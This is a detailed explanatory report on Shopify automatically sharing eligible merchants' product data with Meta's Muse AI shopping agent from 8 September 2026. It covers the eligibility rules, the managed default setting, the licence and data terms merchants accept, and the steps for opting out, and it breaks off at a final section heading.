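# Shopify's default enrolment of merchants in Meta's Muse shopping channel

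## Shopify, Muse and the launch of 8 September 2026

Shopify is a Canadian company that provides software for running a shop. In this report, a "merchant" is a business that runs its online store on Shopify. Each merchant gets a website, a checkout, payment processing and an "admin", the private control panel where the owner lists products, sets prices and tracks orders. Shopify's home page also advertises tools for selling in person, on social media and through AI chat services.

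On 8 September 2026 Shopify added Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to the AI services on that list. Meta launched a personal AI agent, Muse, in the United States the same day. Shopify began sharing the products of eligible stores with Meta by default, so that Muse could find them for shoppers and help sell them. Store owners who did not want to take part had to find a setting and change it.

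### AI shopping agents and what Muse can do

*Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) defines agentic AI as software that performs tasks on a user's behalf instead of only responding to queries. A shopping agent is agentic AI that searches for products, compares them, answers follow-up questions and, if it has a means of payment, places the order. The industry calls this agentic commerce.

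Shopify's guide for merchants, *How agentic commerce works*, uses the example of a shopper who asks for a birthday gift for a ten-year-old who likes art, then narrows the request to things under $30. The guide also explains the company's commercial interest. In the first quarter of 2026, traffic from AI services to Shopify stores was eight times what it had been a year earlier, and orders from AI-powered searches had grown nearly thirteenfold. Without the starting volumes, a merchant cannot tell from these growth rates how many orders to expect.

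Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an agent that people message much as they would a friend, in Muse's own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can send an email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working on longer jobs after the user closes the app. Each person's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, in effect a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own web browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can name their agent and give it an avatar. Meta offers most of the service free and sells subscriptions to people who want more. The company says it keeps users' conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems.

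Two weeks after the launch, Muse was at the top of the App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit, as AI commerce starts* (2026). But that ranking measures downloads, and people who install an agent to tidy their inbox may never shop with it.

Meta's launch post lists purchases among the sensitive actions that Muse must check with its user before taking. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes the check, a card with explicit buttons to accept or reject. Meta's designers kept these cards for actions that are hard to undo because they reasoned that people who are prompted at every step learn to approve everything. Muse therefore browses and compares without asking, but asks before it buys. Most of this rests on Meta's own account, but Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code on launch day, found an "Allow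 or Deny" step before each of its automated checkout routes.

The approval card protects the shopper, but it is not how a merchant agrees to be in Muse. That agreement comes from a setting in the admin, which Shopify has already switched on.

### One pair of shoes, from the store to Muse

Suppose that a small store lists a running shoe at $75, and that a shopper in Ohio asks Muse for running shoes under $80. (The request is adapted from a Spanish commentary, TIC's en la Web's *Shopify mete tu catálogo en Muse de Meta sin pedir permiso* (2026), where the budget is 80 euros. The title means "Shopify puts your catalogue in Meta's Muse without asking permission".)

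Before the shopper types anything, Shopify automatically includes the shoe's listing in Shopify Catalog if the store and the product meet its requirements. Shopify Catalog is a structured collection of product data from stores across the platform. According to Shopify's help pages, it mainly contains titles, descriptions, images, prices, options and availability. "Structured" means that each fact is in its own labelled field, so a program can check whether the price is below 80 and whether a size 9 is in stock without having to work out which number on a web page is the price.

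According to its guide, Shopify also uses machine learning and records of past transactions to infer product attributes that the merchant did not supply. The guide's example is a candle that a merchant has filed under "home decor" and that Shopify identifies, from purchase patterns, as a popular Mother's Day gift. If the merchant changes the price or runs out of stock, Shopify passes the change on to the AI services that use the data.

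Those services, the AI channels, are outside AI products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and now Muse through which shoppers can find a store's goods. Without the Catalog, they would have to scrape the store's public pages, or copy them by machine. Shopify warns merchants that scraping often yields old prices and wrong stock levels. The company is promoting its own alternative, but a scraped price is indeed only as current as the service's last visit to the page.

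Agentic Storefronts is the Shopify feature that connects stores to AI channels. Merchants see it as a page in the admin with the channels, their settings and some sales figures, and they have no second shopfront to design. When Meta joined on 8 September, the visible change for our shoe seller was one more name on that page.

*Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* (Purva, 2026) reports, citing Shopify's launch post, that Muse searches Shopify Catalog for matching products whenever someone asks it to shop. The $75 shoe fits the shopper's request, so it appears in the search results along with other stores' shoes. According to Shopify's help pages, each channel, in this case Meta, controls the final ranking and wording, and a place in the Catalog does not guarantee that a product will appear in any particular answer. If Muse picks the shoe, the shopper sees the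 listing in the conversation and can ask about it there.

A shopper who wants the shoe pays on the store's website or, where the option exists, within Muse. Purva notes that orders placed inside Meta's service still appear in the Shopify admin, which attributes them to Meta. The merchant packs the order and handles any return. Shopify's general position on AI channels is that the merchant remains the "merchant of record", meaning the legal seller.

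### The order of events

Both the feature and the use of defaults predate Muse. Shopify (2025) introduced Agentic Storefronts on 10 December 2025, naming ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot as places where stores could appear. Shopify said that merchants could switch each AI platform on or off after one quick setup, and its announcement quoted the chief executive, Tobi Lütke, on making every store "agent-ready by default". On 11 May 2026 the feature got its own page in the admin, and Shopify told developers in *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026) that products were automatically accessible to AI channels. By the Muse launch, merchants had had nine months of notice that Shopify favoured defaults of this kind, though none of these announcements named Meta.

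Meta launched Muse on Tuesday 8 September, according to its launch post. Shopify's changelog, the company's list of product updates, has an entry for the new channel with the same date. In it, Shopify states that it shares merchants' products with Meta by default.

TIC's en la Web places Shopify's announcement two days after Meta's, which would be 10 September, the day the commentary itself appeared. That date is wrong: the commentary lists the changelog entry among its own sources, and Purva had already described the new channel in detail on 9 September. The error matters a little for the argument about fairness, because store owners did not have two days to look at Muse before their products went into it.

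On 21 September, Lütke announced on X that Shopify would work with Muse to "enable agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores". Shop Pay is Shopify's payment service, which stores a shopper's details to speed up later purchases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted about the deal the same day. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify, gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) covered both posts on 22 September, along with Amazon's decision to keep Muse off its own site. Product sharing had already been running for thirteen days when Lütke made the announcement, but reports from that week presented the partnership as new, so a merchant who first heard of it then could easily think it began on 21 September.

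The September announcements also differ on whether Shop Pay was available in Muse at launch. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* relays Shopify's launch-day description, which said shoppers could already buy in the app with Shop Pay, but Meta's post of the same day listed Shop Pay as "coming soon". Albu found no public timetable on 22 September, and Kitson (2026) still used the future tense on 1 October in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*.

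On 2 October, Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for search marketers, ran a column by Slobodan Manic (2026), *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*. Manic was less concerned with Muse than with Shopify's default enrolment, which also covers future channels.

From 9 October, Shopify included compare-at prices in the data it sends to AI channels. A compare-at price is the older, higher price that a store crosses out when it marks something down, so if our $75 shoe used to cost $95, Muse could now receive both prices. The change is small and most sellers will probably welcome it, but it shows that Shopify can share more data after a store has joined. On 26 October, Shopify built its Knowledge Base into the admin, where owners can review and publish the facts that AI agents receive about their store, starting from a draft that Shopify prepares from the store's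 site.

### In the Catalog, shared with Meta, on sale inside Muse

Much of the coverage conflates three states that a store can be in. They have different causes, and an owner who wants to change one may not need to change the others.

**Being in Shopify Catalog** depends only on eligibility. According to Shopify's help pages, merchants cannot opt out of the Catalog itself. Shopify also uses the data for other purposes, including search within merchants' own stores and Shop, its shopping app. The running shoe was probably in the Catalog long before Muse existed, and it would stay there if Meta closed Muse.

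**Being shared with Meta** means Meta may use the store's Catalog data. This is what changed on 8 September. An owner can withdraw this permission for Meta alone, and the shoe then stays in the Catalog for Shop and any other AI channel that still has access.

Merchants who already advertise on Facebook or Instagram may have been sending their products to Meta for years. Bily's *Shopify AI channels*, a software vendor's summary of Shopify's documentation, notes that Meta is one of the few channels with an alternative source of product data, the sales channel that a store may already have set up with it. Purva adds that shoppable ads still depend on that older connection, "Facebook and Instagram by Meta", and that the new AI channel does not replace it. For stores already connected this way, the new element is an agent that recommends their products in conversation.

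**Selling inside Muse** requires direct checkout, in which the shopper completes the purchase within the AI channel. Purva describes this as a separate choice, so a merchant can let Muse show a shoe but require shoppers to buy it on the merchant's website. Direct checkout with Meta is also more limited than product sharing, since it is open only to customers in the United States and excludes subscriptions and bundles, among other things.

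Lütke's phrase "all Shopify stores" obscures these distinctions, because it is easy to read as saying that every store now sells inside Muse. The complaint in the TIC's en la Web title, that Shopify acted without asking permission, applies best to the sharing with Meta. It also applies to the Catalog, but the Meta setting offers no remedy there. A merchant worried about losing website visits has a narrower problem, and turning off direct checkout solves much of it.

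A purchase by Muse also does not prove that the store takes part in the Muse channel. Kaziukėnas found that the agent can look for products by querying Shopify Catalog or by browsing the open web like a person, which is slower and breaks more easily but works almost anywhere. It can also pay on the open web, because Stripe, the payments company behind the Link wallet that Muse uses, issues it a single-use virtual card for businesses that do not accept Link. Muse could therefore find and buy the $75 shoe on the store's own website even if the merchant had already cut off Meta's access to the Catalog.

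## How a store is enrolled by default

When Shopify added Meta to its list of AI channels on 8 September, Meta gained access to our running-shoe store's product data without any action from the owner. The store and the shoe already met Shopify's eligibility rules, so the shoe was already in Shopify Catalog. A setting in the admin also allowed Shopify to connect the store to new AI channels as they appeared, so the owner did not have to approve Meta separately.

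### Which stores and products qualify

Shopify's explainer on the Catalog only outlines the rules for being listed, which cover supported markets, product policies, a price above zero, and further quality and safety requirements. Promly's *How to Prepare Your Shopify Store for AI Shopping Channels*, a software vendor's guide from mid-2026, has a fuller list. Direct checkout has extra conditions. Purva reports the ones Shopify set for Meta, and the marketing software company Klaviyo adds that a store must let shoppers buy without creating an account.

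| | To be listed in Shopify Catalog | To sell through direct checkout with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Starter plan or higher; no password on the storefront | The same, plus guest checkout |
| Policies | Completed terms of service, privacy policy and refund policy | The same |
| Market | Ships to the United States or Canada | Sells to the United States, to a customer in the United States |
| Products | Title, image and price above zero; published to the online store; not unlisted, hidden from search engines or in a prohibited category | The same, but no subscriptions, bundles, customizable products or products sold only to businesses |

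Zectox's *Shopify Agentic Storefronts in 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the help pages as of 22 April, says digital products could not be sold through Google's and Microsoft's built-in checkouts, the only ones available then. Purva's list for Meta does not mention digital products, so merchants who sell them may want to check whether they are enrolled.

The shipping rule excludes more stores than readers of the Muse coverage might expect. TIC's en la Web published its warning for Spanish readers, but according to Promly's list, a shop in Valencia that ships only within Spain is not in the Catalog, so it has no products there to share with Meta. A shop in Toronto that ships only within Canada is in the Catalog but cannot sell inside Muse.

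Most of the other conditions are true of any finished shop, so owners tend to meet them without thinking about AI. A new merchant who writes a refund policy and removes the storefront password on opening day has probably also entered the store in the Catalog. Promly warns that if a product breaks one of the rules, it doesn't appear and there is no error message.

The list of requirements can also change. Promly tells readers to check Shopify's current requirements, and on 10 November Shopify relaxed the rules for its Shop app to admit stores that do not use Shopify's payment processing. A store that meets every published rule may still be excluded, because Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026) leave eligibility to the company's sole discretion.

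### What the Catalog holds and Meta can use

The basic fields that Meta can use are the title, description, images, options, price and availability from the merchant's own listing. According to its explainer, Shopify then files each product under a standard classification and infers details such as colour, material, pattern and age group. It also arranges the information into further fields, including key features, technical specifications and an "elevator pitch".

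The record for our $75 shoe may therefore contain a sales pitch that the seller did not write. Merchants cannot directly edit every attribute that Shopify infers. Shopify advises them to improve the source listing, with a clearer title or a more accurate category, so that the inferences change accordingly. According to Zectox, Shopify also advises merchants to put any legal disclosures in the first 6,000 characters of a product description. To follow this advice, a shop would have to move any warnings it keeps at the bottom of a very long description or on a separate page.

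According to Shopify's help pages, merchants can use the "Channel mapping" page to choose which fields supply a product's title and description in the Catalog, without changing the store's website. A shop could therefore give AI channels a plain factual description and keep a more playful one for visitors to its site. Merchants cannot remap the product category this way.

The same page has a control for the compare-at prices that Shopify began sending to AI channels on 9 October. A merchant can set the Catalog to use either the current price or the compare-at price as the product's "list price", which an agent may show crossed out. The Catalog uses the compare-at price only if it is higher than the current one. If our seller doesn't want Muse to advertise the shoe as marked down from $95, choosing the current price should prevent it.

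Shugert (2026), an agency's post about a notice Shopify sent in May, reports that from 25 May Shopify let its AI partners do more with Catalog data, to give them richer signals for finding and ranking products. This matters more to a merchant than one extra price field, because it changed how existing data could be used. The Supplemental Terms also allow Shopify to give a channel the merchant's name and business contact details.

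Agents other than Meta's can also read the Catalog. Shopify's explainer describes it as "available for any agent to read, not a closed list of partners", and mentions small developers and shoppers' personal agents alongside ChatGPT and Copilot. The company's help pages also list shopping sites and AI agents among the Catalog's users. An agent can search the Catalog or look up one product again to get its current price and stock. Our shoe could therefore reach many agents and shopping sites before Meta arrived, including some not named in the admin.

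### The managed setting

The setting that connected the store to Meta sits on the Agentic Storefronts page and carries the label "Allow Shopify to manage for me". It is on unless the merchant turns it off. Bily calls it "a bundle of decisions", and the bundle has three parts:

- **Current channels:** every AI channel available to the store is on.
- **Direct checkout:** shoppers can complete purchases inside each channel that supports it, if the store and product qualify.
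- **Future channels:** Shopify enrols the store in new channels when it adds them.

A merchant could reasonably want only some of what the managed setting covers. A shoe seller, for example, might be glad for ChatGPT and Muse to recommend a shoe but prefer shoppers to pay on the store's website, where they might add a pair of socks. The seller might also want to review each new channel before joining it. The managed setting doesn't allow this combination, so the seller has to turn it off and make each choice separately.

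The third part of the setting, which covers future channels, is the one that applied to Muse on 8 September. The first two parts cover services that an owner can at least look up at the time, but the third commits the store to services that may not exist yet, run by companies the owner may not know or like. A merchant who left the setting unchanged in the spring had, in effect, already agreed to Muse. *Agentic commerce defaults* (Neely, 2026) reports that Google took a similar step later in September, automatically including eligible Shopify products in its own AI checkout.

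According to Bily, merchants who turn off the managed setting and manage channels themselves can also decide whether Shopify enrols them in future ones. A store that had declined future enrolment should therefore have stayed out of the Meta channel. But Shopify's changelog entry lists no exception for such stores. It reads "your products are shared with Meta by default". Owners who switched to manual control before September may want to check Meta's status rather than assume it is off.

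Enrolment leaves so little trace that some merchants are unsure whether it has happened. In *Shopify Agentic Storefronts*, a thread on Shopify's community forum, francesg wrote that the store seemed to be available to AI channels automatically and asked how to confirm it. An employee of an app maker replied, pointing to the Agentic section of the admin. One thread can't show how common the confusion is, but it fits a process that requires no click from the merchant. Bily adds that access to that section depends on staff permissions, so an employee who manages the products may not be able to see which channels receive them.

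### Two possible routes to Meta

Shopify's changelog entry mentions only Shopify Catalog as a route for product data to reach Meta, but Bily's summary of Shopify's help pages lists Meta, Google AI Mode and Gemini as exceptions that use their existing Shopify sales channels as alternative sources. Meta's channel is "Facebook and Instagram by Meta". Shero Commerce's *How to Connect Shopify to Sell on Facebook and Instagram* explains that this older channel fills one shared catalog for a store's Facebook Shop, Instagram and Meta ads.

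Muse appears to search Shopify Catalog directly. RetailBoss and Purva both relay Shopify's description of it doing so, and Kaziukėnas's independent inspection of the app's code also found Catalog searches. If Muse could use only the older channel, the two accounts would contradict each other. Promly describes such a restriction in Google's AI Mode in mid-2026, where a store's products would not appear unless the merchant had published them to the separate Google & YouTube channel, even if the store met every other rule. The same requirement for Meta would exclude every merchant who had never connected a store to Facebook or Instagram, and Shopify's announcement contains no such condition.

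Most likely, both routes exist. Shopify Catalog is the normal one and needs no Facebook connection, while the older channel can supply products from stores that have set it up. Bily's use of the word "alternative" is consistent with this.

A later report, *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026), describes an instruction file for Muse that allows checkout inside the chat only for items in Meta's catalog. State of Brand first reported the file. "Meta's catalog" could mean the old shared catalog or a collection that Meta fills from both sources. The file's wording allows either reading, but the second seems more likely because Purva describes direct checkout as a feature of the new AI channel and mentions needing the Facebook and Instagram connection only for shoppable ads.

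Only the Catalog route is open to a store without a Facebook and Instagram connection. A store with both connections may be giving Meta two records of the same product, and withdrawing Meta's access to the Catalog might leave the other route open. The two records can also differ, because Shopify has let merchants customize product data for each sales channel since 28 October. Neither Shopify's changelog nor Bily's summary explains which record Muse would then use, so it is safer for a merchant with both connections to keep the important facts the same in each.

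With Muse, Meta is returning to selling inside its apps, and the managed setting turns this on for stores that qualify. This may surprise merchants who reasonably took the end of Meta's own checkout on Facebook and Instagram to mean that it had given up on in-app selling. Shero Commerce notes that Meta phased out that checkout in 2025, and that since 26 August of that year shoppers have completed every order from the older channel on the merchant's Shopify store.

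### Earlier defaults, and what notice merchants had

Shopify's earlier default differed from the one it used for Muse. PYMNTS's *Shopify Brings Merchant Catalogs to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Copilot* gives the case for Lütke's December 2025 promise of "agent-ready by default": small merchants depend heavily on discovery by new customers, and an AI system that cannot read a product's details may never shortlist it. The Keyword, a news site, described a process in which merchants enabled their preferred platforms before their products began to appear. "By default" in December seems to have meant that Shopify would prepare the data, but merchants still had a part in choosing where it went.

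According to Eyeful Digital's *What Shopify’s Agentic Commerce Integration Across AI Platforms Means for SEO*, Shopify emailed merchants in January 2026 to tell them that from 26 January shoppers would begin to be able to buy their products directly in Google AI Mode, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. This notice was better than the one in September because it named the channels and gave a start date.

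It is less clear how automatic the January step was. Robo Rhythms, a technology blog, says that OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people pay inside ChatGPT, required merchants to opt in and charged them 4% on top of payment processing fees. Both accounts could be true if Shopify's feature was turned on automatically but OpenAI's checkout still needed a separate sign-up. A store owner who read only the email could easily have missed that distinction.

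The closest precedent for September's default came on 24 March, when Shopify turned on Agentic Storefronts for eligible stores and left merchants to opt out through the admin. By then OpenAI had pulled back from its own checkout, under pressure from merchants according to reporting cited by Robo Rhythms. Shoppers who found a product in ChatGPT now paid on the merchant's own store, and the extra fee was gone. The January email had given merchants two months' warning that their products would appear in ChatGPT, though it described less favourable terms than they eventually got.

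The March change was narrower at first than Robo Rhythms' list of ChatGPT, Copilot, Google AI Mode and Gemini implies. Zectox found that on 22 April Shopify's documentation still described Copilot and the Google channels as early access, not yet open to every store. For many merchants, the March default meant ChatGPT could recommend their products and send them visitors. They gave up little control over the sale, which may have made the default easier to accept. With the Meta channel, the same managed setting also turned on direct checkout for eligible stores and products.

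By late spring Shopify was advertising that it would get merchants' products into AI channels automatically, on *Your products optimized for AI*, a page for its spring 2026 release. The page also says that purchases in Meta ads would soon use the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for agents' transactions with shops that Shopify developed with Google. The Paypers, a payments news outlet, reported plans for one-tap purchases in some of Meta's services. Merchants therefore had some public warning that Shopify and Meta were working together on checkout, but neither source describes a personal agent that would search their products.

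Shopify's Supplemental Terms, last updated on 7 July, list an addendum to Meta's seller agreement among the channel terms that merchants accept. A merchant who read them that month could have worked out, two months before the launch, that Meta was about to become a channel, but not when it would start or that the product would be Muse. Few merchants reread such terms, so for most of them the first notice with a date was the changelog entry of 8 September, when Shopify was already sharing their products.

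## What a merchant agrees to by staying enrolled

A merchant who leaves the managed setting on also accepts contract terms. Shopify's *Terms of Service* (2026), which apply to every merchant with an account, make anyone who uses Agentic Storefronts subject to the Supplemental Terms. Those add the terms of each AI channel that is on for the store. Our shoe seller's listing in Muse is therefore subject to Shopify's general terms, the Supplemental Terms and Meta's terms.

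Shopify updated the Supplemental Terms again on 6 October, four weeks after Muse joined. Only the date and the title of Meta's document changed from the July version. The title no longer ends in "for Shopify Merchants".

### Acceptance without a click

Under section 3 of the Supplemental Terms, a merchant accepts a channel's terms "to the extent the Participating Channel is enabled for your Shopify Store". If Shopify adds a channel later, the merchant's "continued participation" counts as acceptance of the new channel's terms.

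The managed setting turned Meta on for our shoe seller on 8 September. By staying in Agentic Storefronts, the seller accepted Meta's terms without signing or clicking anything. Section 3 sets no waiting period for reading them first. A store that has Meta switched off is not subject to Meta's terms, even if it still uses other channels.

In its general terms, Shopify promises reasonable advance notice of changes that materially harm a merchant's rights, by email, in the admin or by similar means, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, among others. Whether a new channel counts as such a change is open to argument. Shopify could reply that merchants agreed in advance to new channels and can switch off any they dislike. A merchant could answer that a new contract with Meta is the kind of change Shopify should email merchants about. A merchant with a billing address in the United States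 or Canada would have to make that argument in Ontario's courts.

Shopify is not a party to Meta's terms, and it disclaims liability for what Meta does as a channel. If Muse describes a shoe wrongly and the seller loses money, the seller has no claim against Shopify under the Supplemental Terms for Meta's mistake.

### Meta's addendum

Meta's document is called the "Addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement". A readable public copy is hard to find, so for now its contents have to be inferred from related documents.

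The closest parallel to Meta's addendum is Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum*, a contract directly between Google and the merchant that overrides Google's ordinary merchant terms where the two conflict. Meta's probably works similarly. Google's contract is with a business that "accepts this Addendum electronically", which seems to mean clicking to accept. If Meta uses the same wording, a merchant who never clicked could dispute having accepted the addendum, regardless of Shopify's section 3.

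Meta's *Onsite Checkout Payments Features Terms and Conditions*, which predate Muse, are part of the Seller Agreement that the addendum modifies. They make merchants responsible for disputes and returns and forbid them to charge extra for using Meta's checkout. Meta can cancel or refund an order if it reasonably believes that the order breaks its rules or that cancelling may prevent a financial loss. One clause on Shopify sellers mentions fees "charged by Spotify directly", apparently meaning Shopify.

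The addendum determines whether these rules apply to a purchase in Muse. This matters most to shops that make goods to order, because a refund after production has started could leave them with an item nobody else wants.

Merchants with a Facebook or Instagram presence may also have given Meta rights directly. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from Meta's Commercial Terms of March 2024 in which businesses license the content they share, post or upload in connection with Meta's products. It is unclear whether that clause covers a photograph that Shopify, rather than the merchant, sends to Meta.

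### The licence to photographs and designs

Section 5 of the Supplemental Terms extends a licence that merchants already give Shopify in the general terms. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and it covers what Shopify calls "Materials", which include photographs, videos, graphics, text, trademarks, product reviews, and the products themselves with their descriptions and prices. Merchants keep ownership of their work and can license it to others.

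Under section 5, Shopify can copy, display, analyse and index these Materials on AI channels, and create derivative works from them. It can also sublicense them, passing its permission on to the companies that run the channels and to their affiliates. Those companies can then use the Materials "in connection with their platforms, systems, and services".

If our seller photographed the shoe, Shopify can therefore let Meta show the picture in Muse, crop it or combine it with pictures of other shoes, without paying the seller. A shop that sells art prints risks more, because its product photograph may be a complete copy of the artwork. Section 5 does not expressly allow anyone to print the artwork on T-shirts, and it would be a stretch to read terms about shopping channels that way, but no sentence rules it out.

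The general terms also contain a waiver of moral rights, an author's rights to be credited and to object to distortions of the work. Anyone who obtains rights through Shopify can rely on this waiver. An owner who took the store's photographs would therefore have weak grounds to complain if Muse left out a credit or altered a picture badly.

Many shops also use pictures that belong to someone else. In section 5 the merchant promises to have all the rights needed for these uses, but a freelance photographer may have licensed the pictures only for the shop's own website. If the photographer brings a claim against Shopify over their use in Muse, the general terms require the merchant to cover Shopify's costs. A merchant who uses images from freelancers or suppliers should check the agreements with them before studying the details of Meta's terms.

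The Supplemental Terms do not mention training AI models. Meta could argue that the permission to "analyze" Materials and use them in its "systems" includes training, and a merchant could reply that the section concerns finding and selling products. Shopify has separate rules for its partners. Its *FAQ about updates to our Partner Program Agreement and API License* (2026) announced clarified restrictions, effective 27 February, on how partners use merchant and customer data. It is unclear whether those rules bind Meta as an AI channel.

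According to Shopify's help pages, AI channels use product data for search and to display product details, comparisons and recommendations. This is much narrower than what section 5 permits. OpenAI (2026) includes a similar limit in its terms for merchants who supply product feeds. It licenses the content for surfacing, recommending and displaying products, and separately allows itself to use the content for a search index and to improve those services. Shopify could have put such a limit in section 5, which would have given merchants more than a help page to rely on.

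### The change of 25 May

This licence was in place before Muse. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that Shopify added the sentence on Agentic Storefronts to its general terms on 11 May, and rated the update "low severity". The rating makes sense for the sentence alone, but the sentence points to another document, which contains the licence.

*Shopify's New Rules for AI Shoppers (May 2026)*, an agency post (Noriega, 2026), reports that Shopify sent its May notice to millions of merchants before the new terms took effect on 25 May. Stores not yet eligible would come under the terms once they qualified, and their owners could set preferences in advance.

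Shopify's version dated 25 May already has today's wording on the licence, data sharing and survival. Without the earlier wording, it is unclear which rights were new that day. The permission to "process, analyze, or index" Materials would fit the wider use Noriega describes, in finding and ranking products, since a channel has to analyse products to rank them.

By 8 September, an eligible merchant had been under this licence for more than three months. When Muse launched, Meta became one of the companies to which Shopify could pass the licence on. Merchants who object to the licence itself are objecting to what Shopify did in May, when it at least gave advance notice. They can also object that in September Shopify began sharing with Meta before giving them any say.

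### Customer and business data

When a shopper buys the shoe inside Muse, section 7 allows Shopify to give Meta personal information about the customer and the order. Meta can use it to process the purchase and to show the shopper where the parcel is. Shopify can also disclose this information to prevent fraud and abuse and to comply with the law.

The order-related purposes cover only purchases made in the channel. The wording on fraud and legal compliance has no such restriction, so it could extend to a customer who bought on the store's website and never opened Muse. This wording is not evidence that Shopify sends Meta those customers' records.

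Section 7 also permits any other use that the merchant has authorised, including in the channel's own terms. If Meta's addendum lists further uses of customer data, a merchant who accepted it by staying enrolled has, under Shopify's wording, authorised those too.

Shopify can also share a merchant's business contact details, which for a one-person shop run from home may be the owner's home address and personal phone number.

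None of this restricts what Meta collects for itself. Meta learns from the conversation that the shopper in Ohio wants running shoes for under $80, and Meta's terms and privacy policy govern that information. Both the merchant's and Meta's privacy policies apply to the purchase, so a shop that leaves direct checkout on should make sure its policy covers sending order data to AI channels.

### Leaving Meta after a month

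Section 8 makes merchants responsible for disabling any channel they don't want. A seller could, for example, turn Meta off on 8 October, a month after the launch, and keep ChatGPT and Copilot on. Shopify and Meta can each withdraw their services without notice.

The seller has to turn off everything connected with Meta, not only direct checkout, because the Supplemental Terms apply as long as any feature of any channel is on.

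| Right or duty | After the store leaves Meta |
|---|---|
| Meta's access to the store's products through Shopify Catalog | Ends |
| Meta's terms for the channel | No longer apply through section 3, though the addendum may have its own survival clause |
| Supplemental Terms as a whole | Continue while another channel is on |
| Shopify's licence to the photographs and designs | Continues |
| Any sublicence that Shopify has given Meta | Continues, since no clause ends it |
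| Customer data that Meta already holds | The Supplemental Terms set no duty to delete it |
| Orders already placed in Muse | The merchant must still fulfil them and handle returns |
| The store's place in Shopify Catalog | Continues |

The seller's next set of photographs will not reach Meta through the Catalog, but the seller cannot point to any clause that requires Meta to stop using the photographs it received in September.

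If the merchant turns off every channel, the Supplemental Terms and the section 7 permission to share customer data end. Section 9 keeps Shopify's licence in force, along with any sublicences, the merchant's promise to hold the necessary rights, and the limits on Shopify's liability.

Section 9 still applies if the seller closes the Shopify account and moves to another platform. Under Shopify's general terms, a licence outlasts the store only where Shopify needs it to exercise rights or meet obligations that arose during the contract. Section 9 overrides that limit and sets no end date. A month in Agentic Storefronts can therefore place a merchant's photographs under a permanent licence, when they would otherwise have had more protection after the account closed.

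There is an ordinary reason for the licence to survive termination to some extent. Shoppers may scroll back to old conversations, and copies of a listing can remain in order histories and backups. If the licence ended immediately, Meta could infringe copyright by leaving last month's chat as it was. A clause limited to these leftover copies would have been enough, but section 9 is much broader. Under OpenAI's terms, the licence also survives, and merchants give up the right to seek a court order that would make OpenAI change or delete a service.

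The Supplemental Terms do not guarantee that Meta will remove a store's pictures after the store leaves. Shopify's agreement with Meta may require removal, and Meta has little commercial reason to show products whose price and stock it can no longer check. A merchant whose photographs or designs are the main value of the business should ask Shopify for written confirmation of what happens to them, preferably before uploading new work.

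## What can be switched off, and how

Our shoe seller can cut off Meta's access to the store's Shopify Catalog data in a few minutes from the Shopify admin. The shoe can still appear in Muse, because Meta has other ways to find it.

### Changing the settings

Purva gives the path to the controls as Sales channels, then Agentic. Ecommerce Fastlane's *Why ChatGPT and Gemini Skip Your Best Shopify Products* gives the same path and describes the page as one that "plenty of merchants have never opened". A seller who wants to review Meta's access should go through it in this order:

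1. Take a screenshot of the current settings for every channel, not only Meta.
2. Turn off "Allow Shopify to manage for me", the managed setting that bundles all the choices together.
3. Find Meta in the list and set "Shopify Catalog access", which decides whether Meta may use the store's data from the Catalog.
4. Set "Direct checkout" for Meta, which decides whether shoppers can complete a purchase inside Muse.
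5. Choose whether Shopify may enrol the store in future channels.

Steps 3 and 4 use the names from Shopify's help pages. Step 2 only gives the owner access to the separate controls, so Meta may still be on for a seller who stops there. The other channels also need checking at this point, because the owner is now responsible for each of them.

The screenshot makes it possible to undo a mistake. Bily also recommends writing down which control was changed, for which channel, when, and what effect was expected. A note reading only "we turned off AI shopping" won't help an employee work out six months later why the shop gets no orders from Copilot.

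Shopify's *AI-powered tools* lists Muse among the outside assistants that owners can connect to a store to help them run it, by asking about products, orders and customers. Removing that connection does not take the store out of the Meta shopping channel.

### What each choice stops

| Choice | Settings | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Managed setting on | Nothing | Listing in Muse, direct checkout for eligible products, enrolment in future channels |
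| Keep the listing but send buyers to the store | Managed setting off; Meta's Catalog access on; Meta's direct checkout off | Direct checkout with Meta | Muse can still find the product and send the shopper to the store's website |
| Remove Meta's Catalog access | Managed setting off; Meta's Catalog access and direct checkout both off | Shopify's supply of Catalog data to Meta, after up to seven days | Other AI channels, Shop, web crawling and any older Facebook and Instagram connection |
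| Refuse future channels | Managed setting off; future enrolment off | Automatic enrolment in channels that Shopify adds later | Current channels, including Meta if it is on |

A merchant can combine the last choice with either of the two above it. For example, a merchant who is content with Muse but wants to judge the next service before joining could keep Meta on and refuse future channels.

Sending buyers to the store suits a shop that depends on features of its own checkout. Shopify warns in the Supplemental Terms that custom delivery options, marketing sign-ups and some payment methods may be missing from a channel's checkout. Under the terms, the merchant decides whether that is a reason to disable the channel.

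A merchant can also turn Meta off now and back on later. According to Purva, Shopify charges no extra selling fee for direct checkout with Meta, so a merchant who leaves now loses no discount. That could change if Shopify introduced a fee with a discounted trial. Under the Supplemental Terms, a merchant who disables a channel after its trial ends does not get a second trial on returning.

Merchants can withdraw an individual channel's access to Shopify Catalog, according to Shopify's current help pages. Older guides can be out of date on this point, including one from Monocle, a software vendor, that describes the feature as it stood in spring 2026. Monocle says that turning off Agentic Storefronts removes only the checkout inside the AI service and that products remain discoverable through the Catalog.

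### Products synced through Facebook and Instagram

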